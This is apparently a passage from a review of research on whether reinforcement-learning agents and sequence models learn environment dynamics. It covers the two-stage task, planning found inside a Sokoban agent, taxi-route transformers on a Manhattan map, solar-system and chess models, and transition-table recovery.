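Two other agents are harder to tell apart from one that knows the dynamics, because their choices really do depend on the transitions. One treats the last trial as a cue. If the agent got a reward in state a, or no reward in state b, it chooses A next time, and otherwise it chooses B. Akam and colleagues let an agent learn this rule by ordinary model-free learning, with separate action values for each of the four combinations of state and outcome. Within a block, the cue indicates the better action 80% of the time, whichever action the agent took before. An agent that follows the rule therefore gets a reward on about 60% of trials, slightly more than a simple model-free learner.

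The other agent infers which of the two states is currently more likely to give a reward. It assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it by Bayes' theorem after every trial, allowing for a small chance that the reward probabilities have just swapped. A reward in state a multiplies the odds in favour of a by four, and a trial there without a reward divides them by four. This works like the tiger counter, except that older evidence counts for less. The agent then follows a fixed rule, choosing A when a is probably better and B otherwise.

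In the simulations, this agent earned about as much as the model-based one and looked very similar in every regression that Akam and colleagues ran. Its rule would be the same if common transitions occurred 60% or 90% of the time, so it doesn't contain the 80% figure. It has some knowledge of the dynamics, since its belief update uses the chances of reward and the rate at which they swap. But it doesn't predict where its own actions lead, which is the knowledge the task was supposed to detect.

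Akam and colleagues call the inferred state "a form of world model" but do not count the agent as model-based, since it never predicts the next state from the chosen action. Under the terminology used here, it has a belief state, part of the dynamics and a habit. (They gave it the habit ready-made and did not simulate how it would learn one.)

### Conditions, remedies and replies

These strategies depend on action A always being the best way to reach state a throughout the task. Subjects discover this only after seeing the payoffs swap many times, so long training makes the strategies more likely, and a larger contrast between good and bad options makes them more worthwhile. Animal experiments typically have both long training and a large contrast. People usually complete only about 200 trials, and experimenters usually explain the transitions to them first, so Akam and colleagues doubt that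 the strategies explain most of the human results. But they suggest that people may adopt them with practice, because after much more training, people can keep behaving in a way that looks model-based while doing a second demanding task.

Experimenters can tell the agents apart in some cases. The agent that uses the last trial as a cue makes choices that don't depend on anything earlier. The agent that infers the better state does use earlier trials, and Akam and colleagues could separate it from the model-based agent only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. They had 100,000 simulated trials per agent, and they expect real data to be less clear-cut because subjects produce far fewer trials and may mix strategies.

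They suggest limiting training, recording neural activity or, most usefully here, reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A usually leads to a in some periods and to b in others. The rule "choose A when a is better" then fails whenever the transitions have flipped. To do as well as before, a subject has to keep track of which action currently leads where. She could store that fact as a model or include it in a belief about a larger hidden state, but either way her memory must contain information about the dynamics.

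Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, trace the spurious pattern to unequal chances of reward. In their simulations, a model-free agent shows it when the reward probability is fixed at 0.8 in one final state and 0.2 in the other, but not when it is 0.5 in both. Reward probabilities that change too slowly have the same effect, because one first choice stays better than the other for a long time. They propose adding two variables to the analysis, one for the agent's first choice and one for the final state it reached. They also found that if the reward probability is 0.8 in both states, a model-based agent becomes less likely to repeat its choice after common transitions, whether or not it was rewarded. They recommend simulating both kinds of agent on any new version of the task before interpreting the data.

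Kool and colleagues confirmed that planning does not increase reward on the original task, across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice. It also gave no extra reward in one published variant and almost none in another. When they redesigned the task so that planning did increase reward, people relied on it more. A subject who looks model-free on the original task may therefore know the transitions but see no point in using them. The test can be wrong in both directions, since a subject without a model can also pass it.

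### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull boxes back, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, so tracking its state is trivial, and any look-ahead must come from something other than tracking.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban from reward alone, with no component for predicting the environment. Its network has recurrent layers that run several times before each move. It played well, and better with extra time to compute, which suggested planning but did not prove it. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent of this type and looked for plans inside it in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

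For each square of the 8-by-8 board, the researchers used linear decoders to predict whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent would later push a box off it, and which way. The decoders were far more accurate when they used the network's activity than when they used the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some plans grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and in several examples the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

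Then they edited the plans. They built puzzles in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the direction that the decoder associated with "never" to the activity for each square on the short route, and the direction for a push towards the long route to the activity for the box's starting square. In the network's last layer, this made the agent solve the puzzle by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions of similar size. A similar edit to the agent's own walking route worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions. The evidence is weaker in the first layer, where the box edits worked 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%.

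Steering an agent does not prove that it knows the dynamics, as the tiger counter shows. But these edits only blocked the short route and suggested the first step of the long one, so the agent had to work out and follow the rest. To do that, it needs information about how pushing moves a box and where walls stop the box. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps before moving. The board did not change, so the agent received no new information, but the decoded plans became more accurate predictions of what it went on to do. The improvement must have come from computation on what it already knew. During training, the agent's ability to solve more puzzles with extra time appeared along with the decoded plans.

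This is good evidence that an agent trained only on reward can learn how its actions change its environment and use that knowledge to choose actions. But it is not a full test of the dynamics, because Bush and colleagues did not change the rules of the game. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the agent could replan if, say, boxes slid two squares. Their definition of planning requires predicting consequences but not an explicit model, and their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. The network's layers are also laid out like the board, which makes plans of this kind easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment.

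### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A sequence model trained on an agent's moves can also learn the agent's environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in worlds with finitely many states, where a given move from a given state always leads to the same next state.

The paper first shows why the usual test, whether the model's next move is legal, is weak. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each, a program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

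Their alternative compares whole sequences. In the compression test, the model should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place. In the distinction test, the two routes lead to different places, and some continuations are possible from only one of them. The model should accept those continuations only after the route that leads there. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training data were shortest routes for some models, shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances for others, and random walks for the rest.

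| Training routes | Next turn legal | Current position decoded | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows results from a test in which the researchers forced detours on the model. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, then let it continue. When this happened on 1% of turns, the models trained on shortest routes produced a valid route about two thirds of the time, down from almost always. The model trained on random walks did well until the detours became very frequent, and fell to 51% when they affected 75% of turns.

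Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes each model produced. Even the random-walk model's map contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible directions. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

These tests can't separate the two kinds of knowledge. A model might reject a legal turn because it has the wrong streets for that intersection, or because it has lost track of which intersection it is at. Their position decoder suggests the model tracked its position well, but a decoder that is right 99% of the time on ordinary rides may do worse on unusual ones. The network also may not use the position the decoder finds.

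Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity to find out which kind of failure it was. They extracted a direction in that activity for each intersection and found that it encodes the intersection's legal turns. Decoding the turns directly from these directions gave exactly the right set for 99.4% of intersections.

They then tested the transitions. They inserted the direction for one intersection, fed the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%, out of more than 4,500 candidates. This test is close to looking up an entry in a transition table. In a second test, they trained a linear decoder for each turn to predict the next intersection. The decoders were right 89.2% of the time at held-out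 intersections. The first test is more convincing, because the decoders in the second could themselves learn that turning north moves the taxi north.

The network had most of the map, and its errors came from losing track of its position. Its codes for intersections overlap because 90% of their variation lies in only 244 of the 1,600 dimensions of its activity. Rides started a median of 9 moves from the destination in training and 32 in the test. On long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection sometimes dominated. The network then chose a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one.

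The network made an illegal move this way on 8.5% of test rides. Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of the illegal moves into four kinds. Depending on the kind, clearing the interference from the position code removed 63% to 90% of the probability that the network had given to illegal moves, without any need to correct streets.

The compression scores had the same source. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at one intersection, and the network located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Moving the destination farther away for the same two routes cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. So the score measured how well the network tracked its position on long rides after the routes had met.

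This model is a real example of the office robot that has a map but still gets lost, and it shows how a failure to track can look like a failure to know the dynamics in a behavioural test. The result should not be extended to the models trained on shortest routes, because those routes leave out turns that a sensible driver would avoid, whereas random walks eventually take every legal turn. A model trained on shortest routes may therefore lack parts of the map altogether, in which case one would expect it to collapse after a few detours.

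### Reusing what a network has learned

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a trained network relies on the state of the world when it learns something new. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state, so their test is more about tracking the current state than about knowing how states change.

In one test, a network trained to predict sequences was trained further on a small set of examples in which each state has a random label, 0 or 1. If the network organises its inputs by state, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same state, and usually different labels to sequences that end in different states. In a world with five positions in a row, a transformer scored 0.48 for giving same-state sequences the same label and 0.68 for giving different-state sequences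 different labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, although its top predictions were legal moves at least about 90% of the time.

The networks tended to group positions that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a version of this in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. They point out that a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. The grouping is good enough for predicting the next move, but it can discard differences that matter later or for a different task.

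In the paper's most quoted experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions extremely well (R² above 0.9999). When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, it did poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb rather than Newton's laws.

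The network has good observational dynamics for the orbits it was trained on, because it predicts them, but it lacks a form of that knowledge that transfers to force. Part of the failure might also come from the data. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and shows up mainly in how far the sun wobbles. A planet with a thousandth of the sun's mass, five times as far out as the Earth, shifts the sun by about 0.005 of the Earth's distance from the sun, while the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 of that distance. A network that had learned everything in the data could therefore still have been unable to tell a heavy planet from a light one. The comparison system that recovered the correct law had the masses as inputs.

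### Training on the rules and training on the board

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, compared the two kinds of knowledge in chess models trained on lists of moves. Some models learned only to predict the next move. Others learned to predict the full set of legal moves at each point, which the researchers describe as explicitly learning the transition rules. Balogh and Jelasity also trained versions of both with an extra output that had to report the current board position, which teaches the model to track the board.

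They tested 24 models by playing against each one with legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and every model made illegal moves. Against a next-move model trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that played the moves the model rated most likely drew an illegal reply in 17% of games. An opponent that always chose the move most likely to be followed by an illegal one drew an illegal reply in 97%.

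Learning to report the board hardly helped, with rates of 19% and 98%. Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of the chess models, the board that a decoder can read out has no causal effect on the next move. The taxi model did not fail in this way, since its position code does affect its turns.

Learning the full set of legal moves made the illegal replies more common, at 90% and 99%. This may be weak evidence about whether the model knows the rules. If a model has learned to give all legal moves equal probability, a tiny error can make an illegal move the most probable. Knowing which moves are legal is also only part of knowing the dynamics of chess, which include what the moves do to the board.

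### Whose transitions does the researcher recover?

Researchers can group a network's activity into states, count how often one state follows another, and compare the result with the true transition table. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) did this with small transformers trained on sequences from processes with four hidden states and six symbols. It is a small, single-author preprint, but it includes a control that many other studies lack.

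When the symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, the recovered transition table was close to the true one. The error, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.114, compared with 0.379 when the states were shuffled. But an untrained network did almost as well, with an error of 0.120. A linear decoder could also read beliefs from untrained networks about as well as from trained ones. When the symbols were less informative, training helped somewhat, with an error of 0.221 for the trained network and 0.271 for the untrained one. When they were barely informative, neither network did better than shuffling.

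This is because the counted transitions come from the data. Any system whose activity reflects the current state passes through its own states in the same order as the world does, just as a reliable gauge's log contains the machine's breakdown rate. Better tracking therefore gives a better table even if the network has learned nothing about the transitions. The test that Beckmann and colleagues ran on the taxi model doesn't have this weakness, because they supplied the starting intersection and the turn, and the network had to produce the next intersection.
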